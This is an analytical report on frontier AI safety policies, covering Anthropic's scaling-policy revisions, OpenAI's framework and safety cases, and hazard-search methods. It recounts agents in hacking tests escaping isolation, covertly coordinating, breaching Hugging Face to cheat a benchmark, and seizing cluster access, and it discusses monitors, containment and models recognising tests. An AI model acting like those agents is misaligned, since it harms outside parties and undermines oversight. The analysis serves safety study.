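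In 2023 METR asked developers not to change their policies hastily or in secret. Anthropic's rules guard against secrecy better than haste, because the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, without advance notice or a comment period. The rules require the company to record what changed but not why, although it usually gives reasons. The changelog's shortest entry for a revision is for version 3.0, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite, with a link to an explanation elsewhere.

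The Trust cannot veto amendments to the policy. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessments, and it can veto a decision to go ahead only if Anthropic justifies that decision largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. The board must also approve such a decision. The board could remove the Trust's veto by amending the policy, and would only have to consult the Trust first.

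About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Staff can also report breaches anonymously. Neither measure would detect a harmful amendment that went through the proper steps, though laws such as California's SB 53 now impose separate duties.

### Early lapses and a withdrawn promise

When Anthropic replaced the first version in October 2024, it admitted four lapses. Three were the replaced replication tasks, the missing sixfold buffer and the omitted testing techniques. The fourth was that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.

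Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses by changing the rules. It extended the interval to six months, cleared up the ambiguity about replacing tests, and dropped the fixed buffer. It responded to the fourth, the missing techniques, by starting to track the gaps. The three-day delay was trivial, especially since staff had used the time to improve the tests. Anthropic also deserves credit for disclosing lapses that outsiders would have struggled to find. But if a company can relax a rule after breaking it, later full compliance is weaker evidence that it has become more careful.

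Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would have needed ASL-4 tests by the time it had models that required ASL-3 safeguards. It withdrew this promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so defining a whole level at once added needless complexity. It switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025.

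In exchange, Anthropic promised to reconsider its entire list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new promise was arguably better suited to unforeseen hazards, since the old one required new tests but didn't require Anthropic to consider what the list might be missing. It was also weaker, because Anthropic could reconsider the list and change nothing. Version 3.4 contains neither promise.

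### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides that commitment in two. For each capability threshold, a table lists in separate columns what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

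Anthropic's own plans for automated research differ greatly from what it recommends for all developers. It plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of its important AI development work and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour. It recommends that developers be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with full access could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

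Version 3.4 still contains a promise to delay development and release in two situations, both of which involve a model past the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It then delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
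- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic then delays until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither promise applies if one competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic also does not promise to delay over a model that is dangerous only because of its skill with weapons or cyberattacks, or because of a hazard nobody has listed.

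The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Version 2.2 already had a similar exception in a footnote. The treatment of doubt changed more. Version 2.2 required stronger safeguards when Anthropic was unsure of a model's abilities, while under version 3 Anthropic has no duty to delay if it can't tell what its competitors are doing.

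### Goals in place of promises

Anthropic said it had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act together before models reached the higher levels. Instead, the thresholds proved ambiguous, the US government prioritized competition and growth, and some of the safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, RAND's highest security level is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

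Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This is a good argument for an exception when competitors are reckless, but it does not explain why Anthropic limited the remaining promise to automated research. If Anthropic were far ahead with a model that could help design new biological weapons, a delay would not hand the lead to a careless competitor. Anthropic says it will apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to such a model, but it does not promise to delay if they are inadequate.

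Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. The best evidence for this view is his account of the pressure inside Anthropic to find that models were below the thresholds. A promise to pause gives everyone who wants to release a model a reason to dispute the test results, whereas staff can be more honest about missing a goal because that doesn't stop a release.

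Anthropic now publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because the company can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal system that found at least as many ways around its weapons filters as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting its deadline of January 1, 2027, but it finished on October 6, 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

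So at least one goal led Anthropic to do work ahead of time, even without a penalty. But Anthropic chose a goal it thought was achievable and judged the result itself, so the episode shows little about what it would do if a goal conflicted with a profitable release.

Critics objected that Anthropic had dropped a promise people relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old commitment, but argued that it had made future trust and coordination harder. In a follow-up two days later, thezvi called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also relayed policy analyst Peter Wildeford's argument that voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic does not follow its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it is ahead.

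The point about trust is the strongest of these, because Anthropic's remaining promises depend on it. Anthropic will match careful competitors only if it can believe their safety arguments, and they would have to believe Anthropic's. But if Anthropic had left in place a promise it expected to break, breaking it later would have damaged trust more than changing it beforehand.

### Risk Reports and unlisted hazards

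The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they might cause catastrophic harm, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also say when its models pose a significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

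Version 3.4 requires each report to give the criteria Anthropic used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. This helps with unforeseen hazards, because readers can see why a risk was left out and dispute the reasoning. But Anthropic doesn't have to search for new hazards, and a report that covers only the four listed threats meets the minimum. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic does argue that its threat modelling is sufficient, but it does so in the chapter on misaligned models.

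The reports must cover every model Anthropic has released to the public. They must cover an internal model only if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The corresponding sentence in version 3.0 referred more generally to "significant risks".

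The current rule names only two of Anthropic's four thresholds. Anthropic could therefore use a model internally without including it in a Risk Report, even if the model was far better at designing pathogens or attacking networks than anything the company had released, if it was no better at research and no more likely to act against its developers' wishes. Such a narrow improvement is unlikely, and if a model qualified for another reason, Anthropic would examine its other dangerous capabilities too. Still, the most worrying new ability of Claude Mythos Preview was hacking, and staff had broad access to an early version for six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

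Outside reviewers could notice a hazard that a report misses, but Anthropic does not ask them to look for one. It asks them whether the report gives enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and how the company could reduce the risks. They may publish their concerns. A full review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Trust requests one.

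### The threshold of November 2026

In an early test of the new rules, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on November 5, 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. METR had also examined about eleven weeks of internal data. According to NDTV, it estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023.

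Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". On November 9, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the threshold covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

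The distinction affects what the policy requires. It requires an outside review only when a model in a report crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had not concluded that any current model did. The promise to delay covers a model that Anthropic is about to develop, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Such evidence would be hard to find with OpenAI so close behind. Version 3.4 as worded therefore probably did not require Anthropic to delay anything.

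Under version 2.2, the same determination would probably have required security against state hackers, and Anthropic would have had to pause training if that security wasn't ready. The definitions differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it is the clearest example of what the rewrite changed in practice.

Anthropic took precautions anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported on November 30 that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. The company also delayed the next model's initial training by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

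Anthropic gives something up by taking these measures, which is good evidence that it takes the danger seriously. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described them as voluntary first steps that he hoped "to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, it can drop them without amending its policy. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company was considering another revision, to keep people in control of how it develops its models.

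METR's work also showed a limit of outside review. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that Anthropic "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's findings harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other companies speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

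### Stricter, looser or clarifying

The table classifies the other main changes since version 1.0, leaving aside the definitions of replication and automated research.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests after six months of accumulated improvements, up from three | Looser |
| 2.0 | An affirmative case replaces fixed tests | Stricter about doubt, but harder to check |
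| 2.0 | ASL-2 security no longer has to stop distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers | Looser |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| 2.1 | A review of all thresholds replaces the promise to define the next level in advance | Looser |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insiders | Looser |
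| 3.0 (February 2026) | The general promise to pause ends | Looser |
| 3.0 | Anthropic must publish Risk Reports and a roadmap, and sometimes get an outside review | Stricter |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Clarifying |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | The novel-weapons threshold covers harm comparable to COVID-19, not just far worse, but a model must be able to replace scarce experts | Stricter on harm, looser on capability |
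| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report | Stricter |
| 3.4 | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular staff | Looser |
| 3.4 | Different outside reviewers may examine different sections | Clarifying |

Six changes are looser, four are stricter, two clarify and two are mixed. These totals mean little by themselves, because ending the promise to pause matters more than most of the other changes combined. Apart from the part of the weapons threshold that concerns harm, every stricter change since the start of 2026 is about what Anthropic must publish or who reviews it, and none requires Anthropic to withhold a model.

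More disclosure can still lead to safer decisions, since outsiders can object to a risk they know about. Disclosure works less well for unforeseen hazards, because Anthropic can disclose only what it has thought to examine.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI addressed competition by adding an exception to its April 2025 framework. It could reduce its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

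OpenAI's clause preserved more of the original commitment than version 3 of Anthropic's policy does. OpenAI had to point to a particular release before it could lower its standards, so uncertainty about competitors was a reason to keep the safeguards. However, the requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer is weak. If that developer has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet this requirement. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one with a high-risk system would set the minimum for all of them.

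The test of overall risk has a similar weakness. Ten companies could each correctly conclude that lowering their safeguards adds little risk, even though together they would add a lot. Anthropic has a better procedure for this argument. If it thinks industry-wide risk is high but argues that its own contribution is small, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

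### Commitments a developer would have written earlier

A more radical proposal is that developers should honour the commitments they would have written a few years ago. A cautious developer in 2021 might have promised to stop if a model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system. Under this proposal, a company whose model can now do so should act as though it had made that promise.

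The proposal helps counter people's tendency to get used to each new ability, which can make a capability that would once have seemed alarming look ordinary by the time a model has it. It also covers hazards that were missing from the list, because the developer considers what it would have promised if it had thought of them.

But nobody can establish what a company would have written, and the company that would have to answer the question has a strong interest in the result. Earlier judgements were also sometimes worse than later ones. Anthropic's 2023 replication threshold would have required ASL-3 safeguards for models that the company later decided did not need them, and keeping it permanently would have diverted effort from more serious dangers.

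Existing documents would be a firmer basis. A developer could promise that any amendment loosening its policy takes effect only after a fixed delay, such as 90 days. If Anthropic had promised a 90-day delay, version 2.2 would have stayed in force until May 25, 2026, and Anthropic would have had to judge Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, by that version. It would have had to show that the model was well below the level of an entry-level researcher or else treat it as having reached that level, and the watch list for cyber operations would still have applied.

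A waiting period would also postpone corrections to mistaken thresholds. Anthropic could make exceptions for urgent cases, provided the Trust had to approve each one. The waiting period would stop a company from removing an inconvenient threshold just before a model reached it, but it would not produce a threshold for a hazard that no version had listed.

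## The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's move beyond named hazards

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattacks in July 2026. That month, its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. The threshold mostly restricted which models OpenAI could release, and these were still in testing.

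### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Each attempt used an agent, a copy of the model that works through many steps with software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never meant to release. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra.

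OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to their tasks. Between July 10 and July 13, they got into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

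The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, which made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most agents already had the right answer, because it was easy to work out from code published online. But they had also read that the test checked how a model found its answer, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, and the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

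Some agents refused to join the attack and wrote that it was unethical. Another noted that it had no permission to harm real infrastructure and stopped, but continued when one of the other agents posted a message telling it to go ahead.

### What the framework required

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber capability as High, but not Critical. OpenAI's August account did not include a rating for the research model. If that model was also at the High level, OpenAI had to protect the model's weights during testing but did not yet have to put the wider safeguards in place.

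The framework also depended on risky tests. A developer has to give a model hacking tasks and relax its usual safeguards to find out how well it can hack. OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Keeping those protections on in every test would be safer, but the results might underestimate what the model could do for someone who had removed them. Developers therefore have a good reason to relax some safeguards during a test, though this doesn't justify leaving the test unmonitored.

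The framework had weaker provisions for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 summary of its changes lists undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy only as Research Categories, which have no thresholds. These two categories describe much of what the agents did in July, so OpenAI had foreseen the general hazard fifteen months earlier and put it on a watch list. It does not seem to have foreseen that agents working on separate tasks would find one another and cooperate.

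OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, came somewhat closer to covering a model under test. It applied to models OpenAI had released and "in some cases" to models it used internally, where the risk was that a model might circumvent oversight. But it probably did not cover a model under test, since testing a model is different from deploying it to staff.

The incident also fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but OpenAI called it a "warning shot". A framework whose strongest requirements apply only to catastrophes can easily fail to cover a smaller event that shows how a catastrophe might happen.

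The most avoidable failure was in monitoring. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, in many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concentrated on these uses because it considered them the riskiest. The monitors did not cover every training run or test in which models had tools, and OpenAI had not switched them on for the tests that led to the break-in. Its list of workloads to monitor thus had the same weakness as a list of named hazards, because the danger came from a workload the company had ranked lower.

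### Incidents as a way of finding hazards

An incident can reveal a hazard that nobody was testing for. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that, as the run went on, agents had more often communicated without permission and probed the systems around them. It also found that an agent on an unrelated task had broken into its testing interface to copy the software it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI could have discovered all of this earlier but had no particular reason to look.

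OpenAI had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and accessing the internet when it should have been offline. In early July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service. The security team's repair incidentally erased the agents' messages, and the hacking tests resumed. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They treated the outage as a security fault, although it was also evidence about how the models behaved.

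Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and staff connected the alert to the break-in the next day. A developer that relies on incidents to identify hazards may therefore learn of a hazard after it has harmed an outsider, and may learn of it from that outsider.

Developers can learn from smaller events with much less harm, if someone is responsible for asking what an odd event implies about the model. OpenAI responded by writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. These rules would also help with an unfamiliar hazard, because an employee can report an agent's misbehavior without knowing which category of risk it belongs to.

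### From August to November

On August 18, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment.

OpenAI also introduced a general trigger. It required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests, whether or not anyone thought the model had a particular dangerous ability. For Astra, the rule also covered all other tool use. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detected worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.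 OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

In September, OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more of the company's staff could use it.

On September 20, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI had made since July had proved insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

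The monitors worked much better than the isolation. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that they flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July activity through the new system, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face. The September detection is stronger evidence than the replay because the breach was new to the monitors. OpenAI had used what it learned from the July incident to improve its monitors for the investigation, which may have made the replay an easy test.

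OpenAI published guidelines for future training on September 28, during the pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to make the practices official.

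The guidelines ask for evidence on how the developer has trained the model to behave, how it has isolated the model and how it will monitor the model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, writes a dissent and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

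By November OpenAI had put some of this into practice. It had built a system called Control Room that could stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every task in which a model acted as an agent had to have an approved safety case. The software that ran the model had to get permission from Control Room before producing output. If Control Room broke down, it blocked all requests until staff restored it. This arrangement already covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest.

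OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's safeguards at three stages. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet know how a model will behave, so it relies most on isolation and monitoring. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. When staff start using the model for practical work, and later when customers do, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to escape the research environment, so that staff can find weaknesses first.

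This fills much of the gap that the July incident exposed, since OpenAI now has requirements before release that do not depend on a model reaching Critical. But OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by then. None of the latest entries on its *Safety* news page on November 10 announced one, and the November 18 account is a blog post. According to the post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the Preparedness Framework, that group oversees the process and recommends safeguards to the company's leaders. Until OpenAI puts the new practices into the framework, outsiders can't easily tell which of them it has committed to and which are only what it currently does.

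### How a safety case shifts the burden of proof

With a capability threshold, a developer can continue unless its tests show that a model may have crossed it. A safety case reverses the default, because the developer can't continue until it has made a convincing argument that doing so is safe. If nobody knows whether something is dangerous, the uncertainty counts against continuing.

The idea is older than OpenAI's guidelines. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments to justify putting a system into use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

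From 2024, Anthropic's affirmative cases used the same burden of proof, but each one concerned a capability on Anthropic's list. A safety case for a whole training run can be broader. Suppose OpenAI had needed such a case in early July, before it restarted its hacking tests. It might have argued that the agents could not harm anyone outside the company, and supported this with three claims.

| Claim | What OpenAI could have shown in July |
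|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet. | It had tested the isolation, but a team had seen an agent get online in May. |
| If they do, staff will soon find out. | It had effective monitors, but they were not running on these tests. |
| Staff will then stop them in time. | It had an incident response plan, but the rules on who should act were unclear. |

None of these claims mentions Hugging Face, cheating or cooperation between agents. A reviewer could have objected to the second one by asking which monitors were running, without guessing what the agents would do. A safety case can protect against hazards that nobody has named in this way, because keeping a model contained, or stopping it soon after it gets out, works whatever the model was trying to do.

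The first claim shows the limits of the method. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolation, so a safety case could have cited real evidence for a conclusion that turned out to be false. Reviewers might have caught the mistake if they had heard about the observation in May. But the poor communication that kept it from the incident's responders could have kept it from reviewers too.

### Failures that nobody imagines

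A safety case can address only the objections that its writers and reviewers think of. Suppose isolation fails in one run out of 1,000, and the monitors miss one escape out of 100. If the failures are independent, 100,000 runs will produce about 100 escapes, and the monitors will miss about one. Now suppose the agent they missed leaves instructions, and 200 others use them to escape by a route that the monitors can't see. There are now 201 unnoticed escapes. Both failure rates may have been accurate, but the calculation depended on agents in different runs being unable to help each other.

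Before July, that assumption would have seemed reasonable to many reviewers, because OpenAI had designed most of its tests for agents working separately. The dissent report is a sensible way to look for such assumptions, and it should work better than asking the training team to criticize its own work. However, its author works for the same company and may share them. The leaders with vetoes also have an interest in continuing to train models, although reportedly the guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case, and safety counts in performance reviews. Auditors are to have enough access to verify the argument, which would help more if some came from outside the company and could choose what to examine.

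OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An argument based on how the last model behaved may therefore be a poor guide to the next one, so it matters that a new problem can reopen a case after approval. An approved case is also weaker evidence of safety when a model is much more capable than its predecessors, which is when the developer most needs the evidence.

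The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, a narrower scope than the term "safety case" might suggest. The November safety reviews partly fill this gap. But OpenAI's later stages put more weight on alignment, the hardest claim to prove. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, so a developer could have excellent test results and still be wrong about what the model will do elsewhere. OpenAI therefore wants to track whether models recognize tests and to block runs in which they do so too often.

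Layers of protection help with this because they can fail separately. In September, OpenAI was wrong about its isolation, but the monitors caught the breach during the run. A safety case that relied on isolation alone would have given no protection, while one that also required working monitors would have limited the damage. Developers writing safety cases should therefore assume that each safeguard will fail for an unforeseen reason, and show what would happen next.

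### A trigger based on overall capability

Safety cases also need a rule for when developers must produce them. Around December 1, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of overall capability. Infocom, a Greek technology news site, described the plan, drawing partly on TechCrunch's reporting. Altman and Brockman also proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which could change as safety techniques improved. They argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people could understand.

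The post appeared a few hours after Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of frontier AI. Altman and Brockman wanted common standards so that companies that took more precautions would not fall behind. They cited OpenAI's pause as an example of a costly decision it had made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A language model gives a probability to every word or part of a word (a token) that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next. For a text of *n* tokens,

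perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a model that predicted every token perfectly would have a perplexity of 1. A rule based on perplexity would therefore apply when a model's score fell below a set number.

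This has a clear advantage over a list of hazards because a developer would have to show proof of its safeguards at the set level even if nobody had thought to test for the model's most dangerous ability. Perplexity is also inexpensive to measure, and it tends to fall fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, so a company can estimate when a model will reach the next level. It also reflects gains from better algorithms, unlike the amount of computing power used in training, which some laws use as a trigger.

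But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a text a probability of 1/64. If one splits the text into three tokens, its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. If the other splits it into six, its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2, although it predicted the text no better. Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty per character. They would also need to keep the text secret, since a model that had memorized it would score close to 1.

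Pachocki's more damaging admission is that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It may also miss much of what a model learns in reinforcement learning. In July, the agents' dangerous behaviour had become more common during a reinforcement learning run. A trigger based only on perplexity might have applied when the underlying model was first trained, before that run, but not again as the risk grew.

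Altman and Brockman proposed combining perplexity with other evaluations, which could cover this gap if they measured how well models act as agents. But someone would have to choose those evaluations, and an ability that none of them measured could still go unnoticed. The trigger would still be broader than a list of hazards, because good scores on a few general tests would require safeguards even against risks that the tests didn't measure.

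For the first level, they suggested criteria based on how well people can monitor a model, because OpenAI had found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. This is a sensible place to start, given that the monitors worked better than the isolation in September. A company would have to show that it could detect a model's misbehaviour, rather than prove that it had thought of every hazard. However, it could still test its monitors only on kinds of misbehaviour that it knew about or could invent.

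Outsiders could not yet enforce such a rule. OpenAI published its models' progress on perplexity to help create a shared measure, but it calculated the scores on internal code, so nobody else can verify them. Altman and Brockman also did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

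## Ways of searching for hazards that no one has listed

A trigger based on overall capability can require safeguards against a hazard that nobody has named, but someone must still identify the hazard before a developer can set a threshold for it. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues proposed that developers deliberately search for such hazards. Most of these researchers worked at SaferAI, which also grades developers' frameworks.

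### Open-ended red-teaming

Red-teamers often try to make a model do something on a list, such as explain how to grow a pathogen. In open-ended red-teaming, they look for any way the model could cause harm. Campos and colleagues want both the developer's staff and outside groups to do this, and say both need relevant expertise, enough time and good access to the model. They also want the developer to promise not to suppress what the outside groups find.

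A finding is a risk factor that the developer missed when it worked out how the model could do harm. One example is the ability to read very long documents. A developer might think a model is of little use for making biological weapons because it learned little about them in training, and overlook that a user could now give it many research papers to learn from. The developer then has to redo its assessment because there is a new route to a known hazard.

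The developer examines each finding more thoroughly as evidence grows that it matters. At an early stage, staff might draw a fishbone diagram, which groups the possible causes of an event. If the risk looks both new and severe, they write out the steps by which it could lead to harm and estimate how likely each step is. They then revise the thresholds and safeguards where necessary, even if the model is still in training. Campos and colleagues also suggest a register that gives every risk a named owner, a current level and a plan.

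All of this depends on someone recording the first clue. Some of OpenAI's testers thought the April 2025 update to GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, but nobody turned that impression into a finding about sycophancy. Campos and colleagues don't specify how vague a finding may be, or how severe a risk has to look before the developer must analyse it, so a developer could follow the whole procedure and still discard an important clue.

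### Grouping real conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to see what people do with Claude. The system groups conversations without preset categories, so it can reveal uses that nobody expected.

First, a language model writes a short description of some aspect of each conversation, such as the user's request. Clio converts the descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when the descriptions have similar meanings. A standard algorithm then sorts the embeddings into groups, and a model gives each group a title and summary. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to thousands of narrow ones. Analysts browse the result as a map, which they can colour by, for example, how often Claude refused.

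Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations that they had generated in several languages on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It is cheap to run, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, and it sorts ordinary subjects well. But this test doesn't measure how often an analyst looking at the map would recognize an unfamiliar harm.

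Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam designed to rank highly in search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed. Anthropic also uses Clio to watch for surprises when it launches new features and before major world events. Unlike threat intelligence, which starts from suspicious accounts, Clio can start from ordinary use. Because Clio analyzes real conversations, there is also no test for the model to recognize.

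Clio is worse at finding rare events. To protect privacy, it discards groups with too few conversations or too few users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on Clio's privacy, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. With that minimum and a sample of one million conversations, a pattern has to occur in at least one conversation in 20,000 to appear on the map. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, Clio could miss something that happened almost 5,000 times a day. A sample of ten million would lower that to 500 and, at the same price per conversation, cost about $4,900. But no sample size would reveal one person working alone on a weapon, because the group would have too few users.

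Clio can also miss a harm that is common but spread thinly over thousands of topics, as sycophancy would be. An analyst could group conversations by how the model treated the user's ideas instead of by topic, but only after suspecting a problem with that treatment.

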